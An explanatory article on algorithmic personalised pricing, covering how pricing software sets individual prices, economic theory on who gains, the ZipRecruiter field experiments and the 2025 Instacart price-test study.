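# Algorithmic personalised pricing and firms' public pledges not to use it

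## What personalised pricing is and how software produces it

Personalised pricing means using data about a particular buyer to set the price that buyer sees. The data might be a postcode, a purchase history or the path of a cursor across a web page. Critics call the practice surveillance pricing. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, Owens (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that buyers and sellers haggled for most of history, and that the price tag, with one fixed price for everybody, only appeared in the nineteenth century. (Lindsay Owens runs the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy think tank, and wants Congress to ban personalised pricing.) A haggling shopkeeper could size up only one customer at a time, but software can do it for millions in the time a page takes to load.

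The extent of personalised pricing is not well understood, according to the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. Airlines, retailers and ride-hailing companies have been making pledges, meaning public statements that they do not, or will not, use personalised pricing. To judge a pledge, one first has to know what would break it, because many price differences would not.

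### Why two people see different prices

Suppose Ana and Ben look up the same hotel room for the same night at the same moment, and Ana sees a price of $100 while Ben sees $130. The hotel may have personalised the price, using software that quoted Ben more because the hotel's records show he booked two similar rooms last month without looking for a deal.

But two requests are rarely made at exactly the same moment. If somebody else booked a room in the second between them, the price may have gone up for everyone, and Ana would have seen $130 too had she been slower. That is dynamic pricing: changing a price over time with supply, demand or cost, for all buyers alike. It depends on the market state, which is everything that affects a price but doesn't concern the individual buyer (the number of rooms left that night, for example). People easily mistake dynamic pricing for personalised pricing.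 In *Personalised Pricing*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe a traveller who returns to an airline's website and finds that the fare has risen. The traveller can't tell from the fare whether the plane has filled up or the airline has recognised someone who looked before and is probably serious about buying.

The hotel could also be running a price test, which shows buyers different prices, often at random, to measure how demand responds. If Ana's $100 price was chosen at random, the hotel did not use any information about her to set it, although it will learn something from whether she books.

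Or maybe both faced a base price of $130, the price before any discount, coupon or membership benefit, and Ana had a $30 coupon because the hotel noticed that she had looked at the room twice and left. This is a personalised discount, a reduction that some buyers get and others don't because of data about them. Targeted discounts and loyalty programmes are the most common ways retailers personalise prices, according to *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. A shop might send an offer to a customer who hasn't bought anything for a while or who left goods in an online cart. Outsiders have trouble spotting these discounts because, as Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, a seller can post one price on its website and email every customer a different coupon.

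Ana might be a student. A student rate depends on a single fact about the buyer, and anyone with a student card can claim it. The seller needs the number and photograph on the card only to check that Ana qualifies and to stop Ben from borrowing it. Economists class both student rates and most online personalisation as third-degree price discrimination, in which different groups pay different prices. Online, the groups can be much smaller. Spivack's example is a segment of new parents who earn over $80,000 a year and buy groceries online at least once a month. With a few more conditions, the group may have only one member, so there is no obvious point at which a group price becomes a personal one.

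Prices can also differ between customers for more ordinary reasons. Shipping and taxes vary by address. Insurers and lenders charge according to each customer's risk, which the FTC regards as inherent to those products. Sometimes the difference is caused by a fault on the website.

Most of these explanations came up in September 2000, when members of an online forum for DVD collectors noticed that Amazon was quoting them different prices. The Los Angeles Times, in *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*, described a man who paid $24.49 for the film *Titus*, found it at $26.24 a week later, deleted the cookies that identified him as a regular customer, and then saw $22.74. Computerworld reported *Planet of the Apes* at $64.99 in one browser and, seconds later, $74.99 in another. Shoppers suspected the browser, the internet provider or their own loyalty, while one analyst guessed that different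 browsers were reaching price files that were out of sync. Amazon (2000) said it had run a random price test, with discounts of 20% to 40% on 68 titles over five days. The reported prices are consistent with this. The two *Planet of the Apes* prices are 35% and 25% off the list price of $99.98, and the three *Titus* prices are what discounts of 30%, 25% and 35% would give on a list price of $34.99. But the prices don't show how Amazon chose who got which discount. The change after the man deleted his cookies doesn't show this either, since Amazon could have stopped recognising him as a regular customer or just assigned him a new random discount. Don Harter, a professor at the University of Michigan, also said he had seen prices vary at least a month earlier. Amazon refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, made an early pledge: "We've never tested and we never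 will test prices based on customer demographics." That wording doesn't cover purchase history. In CBS News' *Sorry We Did It, Glad We Were Caught*, Bezos went further and said that Amazon did not use its customer database to set prices at all, but he was speaking only about the present. He also admitted that Amazon had never meant to tell customers about the tests.

### How software arrives at a price

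Now suppose that the hotel does personalise. Its system would go through roughly these steps:

1. The hotel collects data. Some of it describes the market state and some describes people. Spivack lists purchases, browsing, abandoned carts, location, age and device type among the data that retailers use, and data brokers, financial institutions and social media among the sources. The detail can be very fine: Owens, citing a 2025 report by FTC staff, says that companies monitor whether a cursor hovers over a "buy" button or starts drifting towards the exit.
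2. Software fits a demand model to past records. For a buyer with characteristics *x*, a price *p* and a market state *m*, the model gives *q*(*p*, *x*, *m*), the chance that the buyer will buy. Past prices need to have varied for this to work. If every guest had always seen $130, the records couldn't show how many would have booked at $100, which is one reason to run price tests.
3. When Ana asks for a price, the software estimates how she would respond to various prices.
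4. It scores each price against an objective that the hotel's managers have chosen, such as profit, sales or keeping customers.
5. It selects the price with the best score, or a discount that brings the base price down to that level.
6. It records what Ana saw and whether she booked.
7. The hotel retrains the model on the new records, so that Ana's next quote can draw on what she did this time.

The estimate for an individual buyer is cruder than critics sometimes suggest. What the hotel would love to know is Ana's willingness to pay, the highest price at which she would still book. It never observes that number. A booking at $100 shows only that her limit is $100 or more. So the software can estimate her price sensitivity instead, meaning how fast her chance of booking falls as the price rises. Say that a stay costs the hotel $40 to provide and that it is considering two prices. The expected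 profit from one buyer is (*p* − 40) × *q*. With invented chances of booking, the sums come out like this:

| Buyer | Chance of booking at $100 | Chance of booking at $130 | Expected profit at $100 | Expected profit at $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 30% | $30.00 | $27.00 |
| Ben | 50% | 45% | $30.00 | $40.50 |

A profit-maximising hotel that can tell Ana and Ben apart quotes Ana $100 and Ben $130, and expects to make $70.50. If it had to quote both the same price, it would choose $130 and expect to make $67.50.

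The choice of objective changes the price even when the data and the model stay the same. A hotel that only wanted to maximise bookings would quote both customers $100. One that wanted to keep customers might also count the later profit a booking brings. Once that later profit exceeds $210, Ben's best price drops to $100 as well.

Personal data can enter the pricing process at several points. It can train the demand model, feed the estimate for the buyer requesting a price, or decide who receives a coupon or enters a price test. Suppose the hotel trains its model on guests' full histories and learns that Tuesday guests are mostly business travellers who barely react to price. It then charges everyone $130 on Tuesdays and $100 on Saturdays. When Ben asks for a Tuesday room, the software checks the date and nothing about him. Ana would get the same quote, so this isn't personalised pricing,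 but the hotel couldn't truthfully claim that personal data plays no part in its prices.

Pricing software that leaves out obviously personal fields may still use proxies, which are data fields that are not themselves personal but carry information about the person, such as a device type or a postcode. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount the case of Staples, an American office supply chain, which charged online visitors less if a rival had a physical store within 20 miles of them. The rule made business sense, since few people will drive far to save a few dollars. But distance to a rival also acted as a proxy for income, so customers on lower incomes paid more on average, apparently without anyone intending it.

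The hotel need not run any of this itself. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), a briefing for state lawmakers, describes intermediaries that retailers hire to adjust prices by algorithm and target them at individuals. As early as 2000, Computerworld reported on a BroadVision product that let online shops fit prices to each customer's buying habits. A vendor could supply a score for each buyer, run the demand model and recommend a price, or handle only the coupons. Spivack adds that a marketplace or advertising platform may decide how data affects the price. If the hotel receives only a number, its staff may not know which data fields went into it.

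### Rival names and definitions

"Surveillance pricing" and "personalised pricing" refer to the same practice, and the choice between them is partly political. *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026) quotes Paul Singer, a lawyer who formerly worked on consumer protection for the state of Texas and who prefers "personalised" because it doesn't suggest that somebody is watching. The FTC has also changed its wording. Its previous leadership used "surveillance pricing", a term that businesses and the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, have criticised, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. "Algorithmic pricing" is a much broader term, since nearly all modern pricing involves an algorithm and many of those algorithms use no data about individuals.

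There is no generally accepted definition of personalised pricing. Owens describes surveillance pricing as "charging different people different prices for the same item based on personal data". Read literally, this covers Ana's coupon and probably her student rate. Owens also includes a case that doesn't seem to fit the definition. Orbitz, a travel site, showed Mac users different and often more expensive options, which changes the rooms people see but could leave the price of any given room the same for everyone.

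In the press release for its draft policy, the FTC defined personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. This definition is narrower because it depends on the seller's reasoning. If the hotel sent Ana a coupon only because she hadn't visited for a year, with no view of what she would pay, the coupon would arguably fall outside it. Whether discounts count is unsettled. *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) notes that the draft draws no boundary between legitimate loyalty discounts and exploitative personalisation. The draft does address a fake discount, in which a customer thinks a price rewards past purchases when it is actually a higher price derived from data about disposable income.

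Maryland lawmakers took another route in 2026 with a law on large food shops and grocery delivery. The law forbids "dynamic pricing", which usually means price changes that apply to everyone, but the final version defines it as setting a price for one consumer based on that consumer's personal data. The bill's history may explain the choice of term, since one version of the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* concerned prices that vary within a business day. Most discounts are allowed because the law exempts promotional offers, loyalty benefits and prices that people get by agreeing to hand over data. A separate bill from the same session, *House Bill 1475*, used "dynamic pricing" for prices that fluctuate with conditions and "personalized algorithmic pricing" for prices based on personal data. It also excluded location from personal data, so it would seem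 not to cover a rule like the one at Staples.

The exemption for discounts matters more than it may seem, because customers can't tell whether the hotel gave a discount or added a surcharge. That depends on what it would have charged without the data, which they can't observe. In the hotel example, the best single price was $130, so using data saved Ana $30 and left Ben's price unchanged. If Ana's chance of booking at $130 were 20% instead of 30%, the best single price would be $100, and using data would cost Ben an extra $30. Ana pays $100 and Ben pays $130 in both cases. The hotel could also set a base price of $130, send coupons to nearly everyone except Ben, and call the result a promotion. This is presumably why Spivack recommends that personalised discounts relate to real baseline prices.

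Many buyers don't seem to find the distinction very persuasive. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in 2016, more than 80% found online price discrimination unacceptable to some extent, and about 65% still did when the question described it as a discount.

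## Economic theory and sellers' own experiments: who gains and who pays

Economists tend to view personalised pricing more favourably than the Dutch survey respondents did. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe economists as generally positive, because a seller that can charge different prices may serve people who would never pay the standard price. But the seller can use the same data to charge other people more. Which effect is larger depends on how the data divide the buyers.

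### Four buyers and one seller

Suppose four people value a product at $10, $7, $6 and $3, and each unit costs $2 to supply. There is only one seller, and the buyers can't resell to each other (otherwise whoever got the lowest price could supply the rest). If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it does best at $6. Three people buy, and the seller makes $4 on each, or $12 in all. A price of $7 would earn it $10, and a price of $3 only $4.

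The buyers also gain $4 + $1 + $0 = $5 in consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. The fourth person doesn't buy, despite being willing to pay $1 more than the product costs to supply.

Now suppose the seller gets data that sort the buyers into groups, and it sets the most profitable price for each group:

| Groups | Prices | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total gain |
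|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $6 | $12 | $5 | $17 |
| Each buyer alone | $10, $7, $6, $3 | $18 | $0 | $18 |
| {10, 7} and {6, 3} | $7 and $6 | $14 | $3 | $17 |
| {10, 7, 6} and {3} | $6 and $3 | $13 | $5 | $18 |

When the seller knows exactly what each person would pay, everyone gets the product and the seller keeps the whole gain. Cruder data can also hurt buyers. With the groups {10, 7} and {6, 3}, the seller raises the price to $7 for the first pair and keeps it at $6 for the second, since one sale at $6 is more profitable than two at $3. Two people pay more, nobody pays less, and the fourth person still goes without. Buyers do much better under the last split, where the data identify only the person who wouldn't have bought. That person now pays $3, everyone else still pays $6, and the seller makes an extra dollar.

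You can't tell from the seller's profit which kind of split it has. Suppose the data pair the $10 buyer with the $6 buyer, and the $7 buyer with the $3 buyer. The seller makes $8 from the first pair whether it charges $10 or $6. If it charges the first pair $10 and the second pair $7, its total profit is $13, the same as in the split that is best for buyers, but only two people buy and neither gets any surplus.

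Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out the full range of possible outcomes. Buyers' surplus can't fall below zero, because nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below what the best single price earns, because the seller could always ignore the data. And the two can't add up to more than the total gain from serving everyone worth serving. Writing *u* for surplus and *π* for profit, the limits in the example are *u* ≥ 0, *π* ≥ 12 and *u* + *π* ≤ 18. The theorem is that there are no other limits. If there are many buyers of each kind, some way of dividing them produces any combination of profit and surplus within those bounds. (Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples to a supporting claim in the paper, but the main result stands.)

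So data could in principle raise buyers' surplus from $5 to $6 while the seller earns no more than before. The 2013 working paper by Bergemann and colleagues describes a way to do this. With 36 buyers, nine of each kind, one group contains all nine $3 buyers plus one buyer each at $6, $7 and $10. The seller makes a $12 profit from this group whether it charges $3 or $6, so it has no reason not to charge $3. The other 24 buyers pay $6. Total profit is $108 and total surplus is $54, or $12 and $6 for every four buyers. But people who value the product equally pay different prices depending on their group, so they have a reason to hide what they would pay.

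A seller that controls its own data has no reason to aim for this outcome. Bergemann and colleagues instead imagine an internet company that holds the data and, perhaps under pressure from regulators, releases only what helps consumers.

Buyers might also be able to choose their own groups. In the split between {10, 7} and {6, 3}, the buyers in the first group would rather be in the second, where the price is lower. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026) analyses the extreme case where switching groups costs nothing. The seller then earns only its single-price profit, and buyers do at least as well as they would under a single price. The man who deleted his Amazon cookies in 2000 was trying something similar. In practice, few people know which group they are in or how to leave it.

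### What competition changes

Personal data can lower prices when a seller has a rival. Suppose a second seller offers a similar product that also costs $2 to supply, and our $10 buyer values it at $9. If both sellers know this, the rival will go as low as $2 to win the sale, which would leave the buyer with a surplus of $7. To match that surplus, the first seller can charge no more than $3. But if the buyer values the rival's product at only $1, the rival can't profitably make an offer, and the first seller charges the full $10.

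In an influential 1988 model by the economists Thisse and Vives, buyers gain when competing sellers personalise prices. Two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street, with buyers spread evenly between them, and each buyer prefers the nearer seller. If each seller charges all buyers the same price, both charge 1 (supply costs nothing in this version). If they personalise prices, each tries to win the other's customers. Prices then range from 1 for buyers at the ends of the street to 0 for those in the middle, so nobody pays more and the average price halves.

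Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, examined how far this extends, using a model with any number of sellers and a much wider range of tastes. Some buyers usually do pay more, namely those with a strong preference for one product, while those who regard their two favourites as close substitutes pay less. Richer people therefore don't necessarily pay more, because someone who values both products highly may get a very good price.

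Whether personalised pricing benefits buyers overall depends on market coverage, the share of potential customers who would buy from some seller if each seller charged everyone the same price. When everyone would buy, personalisation lowers profits and raises buyers' total surplus, provided that weak preferences between products are common enough relative to strong ones. When many people would buy nothing, the result can reverse. One reason is that low coverage tends to go with high costs, so many buyers value only one product above its cost, and its seller is effectively a monopolist for them. Another is that sellers competing for an individual buyer pass on cost increases in full, whereas sellers charging everyone the same price absorb part of the increase.

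Personalised pricing can raise profits and harm buyers overall even when most potential buyers would buy at a single price. In one of Rhodes and Zhou's examples with two sellers, it raises profits once single prices shut out about 11% of potential buyers, and it harms buyers overall once they shut out about 18%. Between those thresholds, sellers and buyers both gain because more people buy. Under other assumptions about tastes, the second threshold is as high as 29%. These thresholds are hard to apply to a real market because sales records don't include people who bought nothing.

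The model also assumes that every seller knows exactly how much each buyer values every product. Buyers can be worse off when only some sellers have this data than when all or none do. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), consumer welfare also falls as two sellers' algorithms become more correlated, because a buyer is more likely to get the same quote from both and so gains less from shopping around. This could matter where competing retailers hire the same pricing intermediary.

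### Personalised prices under a non-discrimination rule

A government might allow personalised pricing but forbid sellers from treating, say, men and women differently. Leaving sex out of the data wouldn't achieve much, since other fields can act as proxies for it. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, therefore studied a stronger rule: among customers who cost the same to serve, both groups must face the same distribution of prices. (US fair lending law imposes a similar requirement on interest rates.)

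The example of the four buyers shows how a seller would respond. Suppose the $10 and $6 buyers are men and the $7 and $3 buyers are women. The seller can no longer quote each person exactly what they would pay, because the men would see $10 and $6 while the women saw $7 and $3. But it can quote $10 to the $10 man and the $3 woman, and $6 to the $6 man and the $7 woman, so that men and women see identical prices. The seller makes $16, only $2 less than with perfect personalisation. The $7 woman keeps $1, and the $3 woman gets nothing because she is priced out to make the two groups' prices match. Strack and Yang proved that, in general, the most profitable scheme matches high-value buyers with low-value buyers from the other group and prices out the low-value buyers, so that only people in the middle keep any surplus.

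They also considered a stricter rule, under which men and women must buy at the same rates and pay the same prices when they do. In the example, the seller does best by charging $7 to the $10 man and the $7 woman, and $3 to the other two. Everyone buys, but the men's surplus rises from $0 to $6 and the women's falls from $1 to $0. In general, too, the stricter rule helps the group that values the product more and harms the other. This doesn't settle which group deserves protection, since people may be willing to pay more because they are rich or because they have worse alternatives.

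### The ZipRecruiter experiments

Theory allows almost any result, so the effect of a particular seller's data has to be measured. The best-known field study is *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), by the University of Chicago economists Dubé and Misra. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription. The buyers were businesses, mostly with fewer than 50 employees, and the standard price was $99 a month.

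The first experiment, like Instacart's later tests on grocery shoppers, was a price test. Over about a month in 2015, ZipRecruiter randomly assigned 7,867 prospective customers to one of ten prices between $19 and $399. Demand was surprisingly insensitive to price. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 cut the share who subscribed by only about a quarter.

Dubé and Misra then fitted a demand model. Employers had answered questions about themselves when they registered, including their state, the type of job and the benefits they offered. The model turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables, *x*, and estimated the chance that an employer would subscribe at price *p*:

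*q*(*p*, *x*) = exp(*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*p*) / (1 + exp(*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*p*))

Here *a*(*x*) is how attractive the service is to that kind of employer, and *b*(*x*) is how strongly the employer reacts to price. With so many variables, an ordinary model would mistake noise for real differences between employers, so Dubé and Misra used LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little. They repeated the estimation 100 times with different random weights on the data to see how uncertain the results were.

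In the second experiment, ZipRecruiter randomly offered new customers the old $99 price, a single price of $249, or a personalised price capped at $499. The table shows revenue per prospective customer, which is close to profit because serving another employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing.

| Pricing | Model's estimate from the first experiment | Result in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
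| $99 for everyone | $25.09 | $22.57 |
| $249 for everyone | – | $37.79 |
| $327 for everyone (the best single price) | $39.01 | – |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | $42.21 | $41.59 |
| Personalised, no cap | $46.57 | – |

The largest gain in estimated profit, 55%, comes from moving from $99 to the best single price, which ZipRecruiter could have found without knowing anything about individual employers. Personalisation raises profit by another 19% over that level, or 8% with the cap. Without the cap, the two steps together produce the 86% improvement over the original price that Dubé and Misra also report.

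The field results matched the model's predictions well, which is good evidence that the method works. They are less conclusive about the benefit of personalisation. Personalised prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.069). The second experiment also didn't test the uncapped prices, which ran as high as $6,292. About a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment. The 19% figure therefore relies on guesses about how employers would react to untested prices.

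### What happened to the buyers

Defenders of personalised pricing often cite the same study. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, cites a trial at "a large digital platform" in which more than 60% of consumers "actually pay less under personalization".

How many employers gain from personalised pricing depends on the price it is compared with. Dubé and Misra estimate that 63% of employers would pay less under personalisation than $327, the most profitable single price. But ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and every one of the model's personalised prices was higher than that. Soon after the first experiment, the company raised its standard price to $249. The median personalised price was $277, so more than half of employers would have paid more under personalisation than at $249.

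There is a reasonable argument for using $327 as the baseline. A company that has learned what its customers will pay probably won't stay at $99 for long, so comparing personalised prices with $99 would count an increase that was coming anyway as an effect of personalisation. But ZipRecruiter did stop at $249, partly because its managers thought customers would find that price easier to accept. Anyone who quotes the 60% figure should say which baseline it uses.

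Total surplus fell 25% even compared with the $327 price, from about $95 per prospective customer to $71. The loss was roughly three times the seller's gain. Most of it fell on a minority of employers facing very high prices, and the estimate again depends heavily on the untested prices. With the $499 cap, surplus was only 2% lower than at $327, though it was 11% lower than at $249.

CCIA also describes the main beneficiaries as people who would not have bought at a single price. Some employers surely fit that description, but personalisation seems to have changed who bought without bringing in more buyers overall. The model predicted that 12% would subscribe at $327 and 12% under uncapped personalised prices. In the second experiment, 15% subscribed at $249 and 15% at personalised prices.

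The employers who paid less tended to be small and to be hiring part-time staff, while those offering generous benefits paid more. This lends some support to another CCIA argument, that discounts for price-sensitive customers often help those with less money. Dubé and Misra tried welfare measures that give extra weight to buyers who get little surplus. By those measures, personalisation was better than charging everyone $327, but capped personalisation was better than charging everyone $249 only when the extra weight was very large.

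Dubé and Misra simulated 62 pricing schemes using different combinations of the registration answers, and all of them left buyers with less total surplus than a single price of $327. But limiting the seller to fewer answers didn't always help buyers. They were over $1 worse off on average when the model could use only the job category than when it could also use employment type, company type and the number of vacancies. A privacy rule that removed a few data fields could therefore hurt buyers, although a rule against using any of the answers to set prices would not have done so in this comparison.

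### Newer evidence from coupons and taxis

More recent experiments mostly concern personalised discounts. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025), a company that emails coupons to its customers tested a new algorithm in an experiment with more than 20 million people, half of whom stayed on the old one. Average revenue per user rose by 4.5%. The new algorithm sent big discounts to people who needed an incentive to buy and "stingy" ones to those who would have bought anyway. It also favoured people who opened many of the company's emails, apparently because they were looking for bargains. The company made the new algorithm the default for all customers in August and September 2024.

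This trial is much larger than ZipRecruiter's, but it compares one coupon algorithm with another, so it doesn't show what customers would have paid if everyone had received the same discount. An increase in revenue could come from extra sales or from smaller discounts for loyal customers. In *Causal Machine Learning for Promotions*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system at the delivery company DoorDash, which varies discounts by customer to get the most out of a fixed promotional budget. They also found gains for the company in online tests.

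The most informative recent work on how personalised pricing affects buyers is a simulation. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises the 2025 study, in which five economists examined Liftago, a taxi platform in Prague. Drivers on Liftago bid for each trip, and the rider chooses among combinations of price and waiting time. The economists used 1.9 million ride requests to estimate how much each rider cared about money and about waiting, then calculated what would happen if Liftago set the prices itself.

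Personalised prices raised the platform's profit by about 8% and drivers' profit by 13%, compared with prices that ignored riders' individual preferences. Riders' total surplus fell by 2% to 3%, although 62.5% of riders were better off. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and fell by about half for the least sensitive.

As with ZipRecruiter, the bigger change came before any personalisation, when the platform replaced the drivers' auction with prices it set itself. This nearly tripled the platform's profit, cut riders' surplus by a third and reduced the share of requests that led to a ride from 62.6% to 47.1%. In both cases buyers had more to fear from the seller learning to use its market power than from it then personalising prices. A pledge not to personalise prices would not have protected them from the first.

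### How strong is the case for personalised pricing?

The best argument for personalised pricing concerns products that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppose the four-buyer product costs $12.50 to develop before the first sale. At a single price the seller makes $12, so it doesn't develop the product. If it can offer the last buyer a price of $3 while charging everyone else $6, it makes $13 and develops the product, and the buyers get $5 of surplus instead of nothing. This case is plausible because software, drugs and flights all have large fixed costs.

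The argument depends only on a discount for people who would otherwise go without, but more detailed data let the seller go well beyond that. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that as sellers divide buyers into smaller groups of more similar people, prices can move closer to what each person would pay, and the seller generally gets more of the surplus. They also say that society as a whole benefits only if personalisation increases sales significantly. ZipRecruiter's experiments showed no such increase, and the Liftago simulation showed a modest one. Strong competition could still turn the result in buyers' favour, but neither study tested that. ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from rivals, and the Liftago simulation changed only one platform's prices.

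More evidence may come from sellers' ordinary records. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, showed how to bound the change in buyers' surplus using prices and quantities from before and after a monopolist divides its market. An analyst doesn't need to know the demand curve or what data the seller used, and in some cases the bounds are tight enough to show whether buyers gained or lost.

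These studies cannot show how common personalised pricing is. The field experiments cover only companies that agreed to work with researchers, which are not a random sample, and simulations such as the Liftago one use prices that nobody was charged. A company that finds personalised pricing profitable in a test may also not go on to use it. In ZipRecruiter's test on its own website, personalised prices earned more than a single price, but its base price was still $249 in 2021.

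## Price tests by outsiders in shops and grocery delivery

Outsiders can test a company's prices without its permission by asking several people to look up the same product and comparing the prices they see. The DVD collectors who caught Amazon charging different prices in 2000 did this more or less by accident. In a well-designed test, everyone checks the price at the same time and in the same way, which leaves fewer innocent explanations for any differences.

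### The Instacart study

Americans use Instacart's app to order groceries from chains such as Safeway and Costco. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) tested whether all Instacart customers saw the same prices. Groundwork Collaborative ran the study with Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation.

The study involved 437 volunteers and five shopping sessions in September 2025. Three sessions used Safeway stores, one in Seattle and two in Washington, D.C. The other two used Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. In four of the sessions, researchers on a video call told everyone which store to select and helped them add the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and didn't buy anything. They chose in-store pickup at Safeway and entered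 the store's address at Target so that their distance from the store wouldn't affect what they saw.

In the remaining session, volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington stores. They saw the same kind of price differences as the volunteers on video calls, so the volunteers' locations probably weren't the cause.

Many people submitted incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong size of box, which left 193 usable submissions, 14 of them from the conference room. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on who was looking. The differences partly cancelled out over a whole basket:

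| Store | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (store A) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (store B) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative puts the average gap at about 7%. The gaps between totals in the table average 6.3%, possibly because the published examples leave some totals out.

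The researchers also noticed that the crossed-out "original" prices Instacart displays beside sale prices varied between shoppers, which a test that recorded only final prices would have missed. Everyone at the Seattle Safeway could buy a box of Premium saltine crackers for $3.99, but the original price was $5.93 for some people and $5.99 or $6.69 for others. Nobody paid more as a result, though some people would have thought they were getting a better deal.

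In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market. The researchers didn't use this much smaller check in their calculations, but it suggests the price differences weren't confined to Safeway and Target.

### Where the $1,200 comes from

The study's most widely repeated estimate is that these differences could cost a household $1,200 a year. Instacart estimates on its website that a household of four adults spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year for the whole household. Seven per cent of that is about $1,220.

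But the 7% is the gap between the lowest and highest totals. The $1,200 is therefore the difference in spending between a household that always gets the cheapest basket and one that always gets the most expensive, if both buy all their groceries through Instacart from stores with similar price differences. Groundwork Collaborative sometimes calls the figure a "cost swing", which is fair. But its claim that a household exposed to average fluctuations will spend an extra $1,200 doesn't follow.

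Instacart called the estimate "completely wrong", arguing that the researchers had extrapolated from short, random tests on an atypical basket as if a household would consistently get the higher prices for a year. If Instacart frequently reassigned customers to new prices, the higher and lower prices a household got would tend to even out. The study can't show whether this happened, since each volunteer signed up for a single session.

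The study also can't show what shoppers would have paid without the price tests. At the Seattle Safeway, 8% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $3.99, 8% at $4.31, 22% at $4.69 and 62% at $4.89, for an average of $4.73. If the normal price was $4.89, the test saved shoppers an average of 16 cents, but if it was $3.99, the test cost them an average of 74 cents.

Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. Two of the researchers, Gardner and Gedye (2026), countered in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group, that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. Both statements could be true, because the standard price needn't be the lowest. The 92% figure comes only from the Seattle store. In North Canton, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

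### What Eversight was sold to do

The pricing software came from Eversight, a company founded in 2013 that Instacart bought in 2022. Instacart's *Empowering world class brands and retailers*, a sales page for the software, describes continuous testing of "untried everyday prices" on real shoppers. The retailer sets rules and a permitted price range, and the software designs, runs and evaluates experiments within those limits.

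Instacart assured retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". Each shopper would see price changes on only a few products, by an amount Instacart called "negligible". Across many stores, however, these changes would form an "orthogonal array", an experimental design that varies several prices so that analysts can separate their effects.

Instacart advertised increases of 1% to 3% in a store's sales and 2% to 5% in what it called incremental margins. When it announced the purchase, Instacart (2022) cited a retailer that raised its margin by 6% after five weeks of price experiments across 30 product categories. It also said retailers could run "individualized micro price point experiments". This could mean personalised pricing, or only that the software randomly assigns prices to individual shoppers instead of whole stores.

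"Smart rounding" was one of the Eversight tools. In a letter to shareholders about the last quarter of 2023, Instacart described it as a machine-learning tool that improves "price perception", meaning how expensive shoppers think a store is, and brings in extra sales. About a dozen retailers were using it. Jacobs writes in *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* that it adjusts prices in small increments to test how sensitive shoppers are to price. The term also appeared in emails between Instacart and Costco that surfaced during the investigation.

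The price gaps that volunteers found on single items ranged from 7 cents to $2.56, larger than the change from $3.97 to $3.99 that the name "smart rounding" suggests. The largest gap was for a box of Clif energy bars, priced at $19.43 or $21.99. It isn't clear how much of this came from smart rounding and how much from other Eversight tools. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) explain smart rounding with a sentence from the shareholder letter about "thoughtfully pricing certain items with high or low price sensitivity", but in the letter that sentence follows a description of separate tools for pricing by item, category and place. The phrase presumably means keeping prices low on products whose prices shoppers remember and charging more for the rest, which a shop can do without knowing anything about individual customers.

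### Were the prices random or personalised?

According to Instacart, it randomly assigned customers to groups based on product category and store location. Some groups saw slightly higher prices than before the test and others slightly lower ones. Instacart said that neither it nor its partners used personal, demographic or individual behavioural data to set item prices, and that only ten retail partners ran such tests. (In December 2025 Instacart ended all item price tests.)

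Target was not one of the ten. It told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copies Target's public prices and adds a charge to cover its own costs. Instacart was trying out different charges at the time of the study, so at two of the five stores it was testing its own markup.

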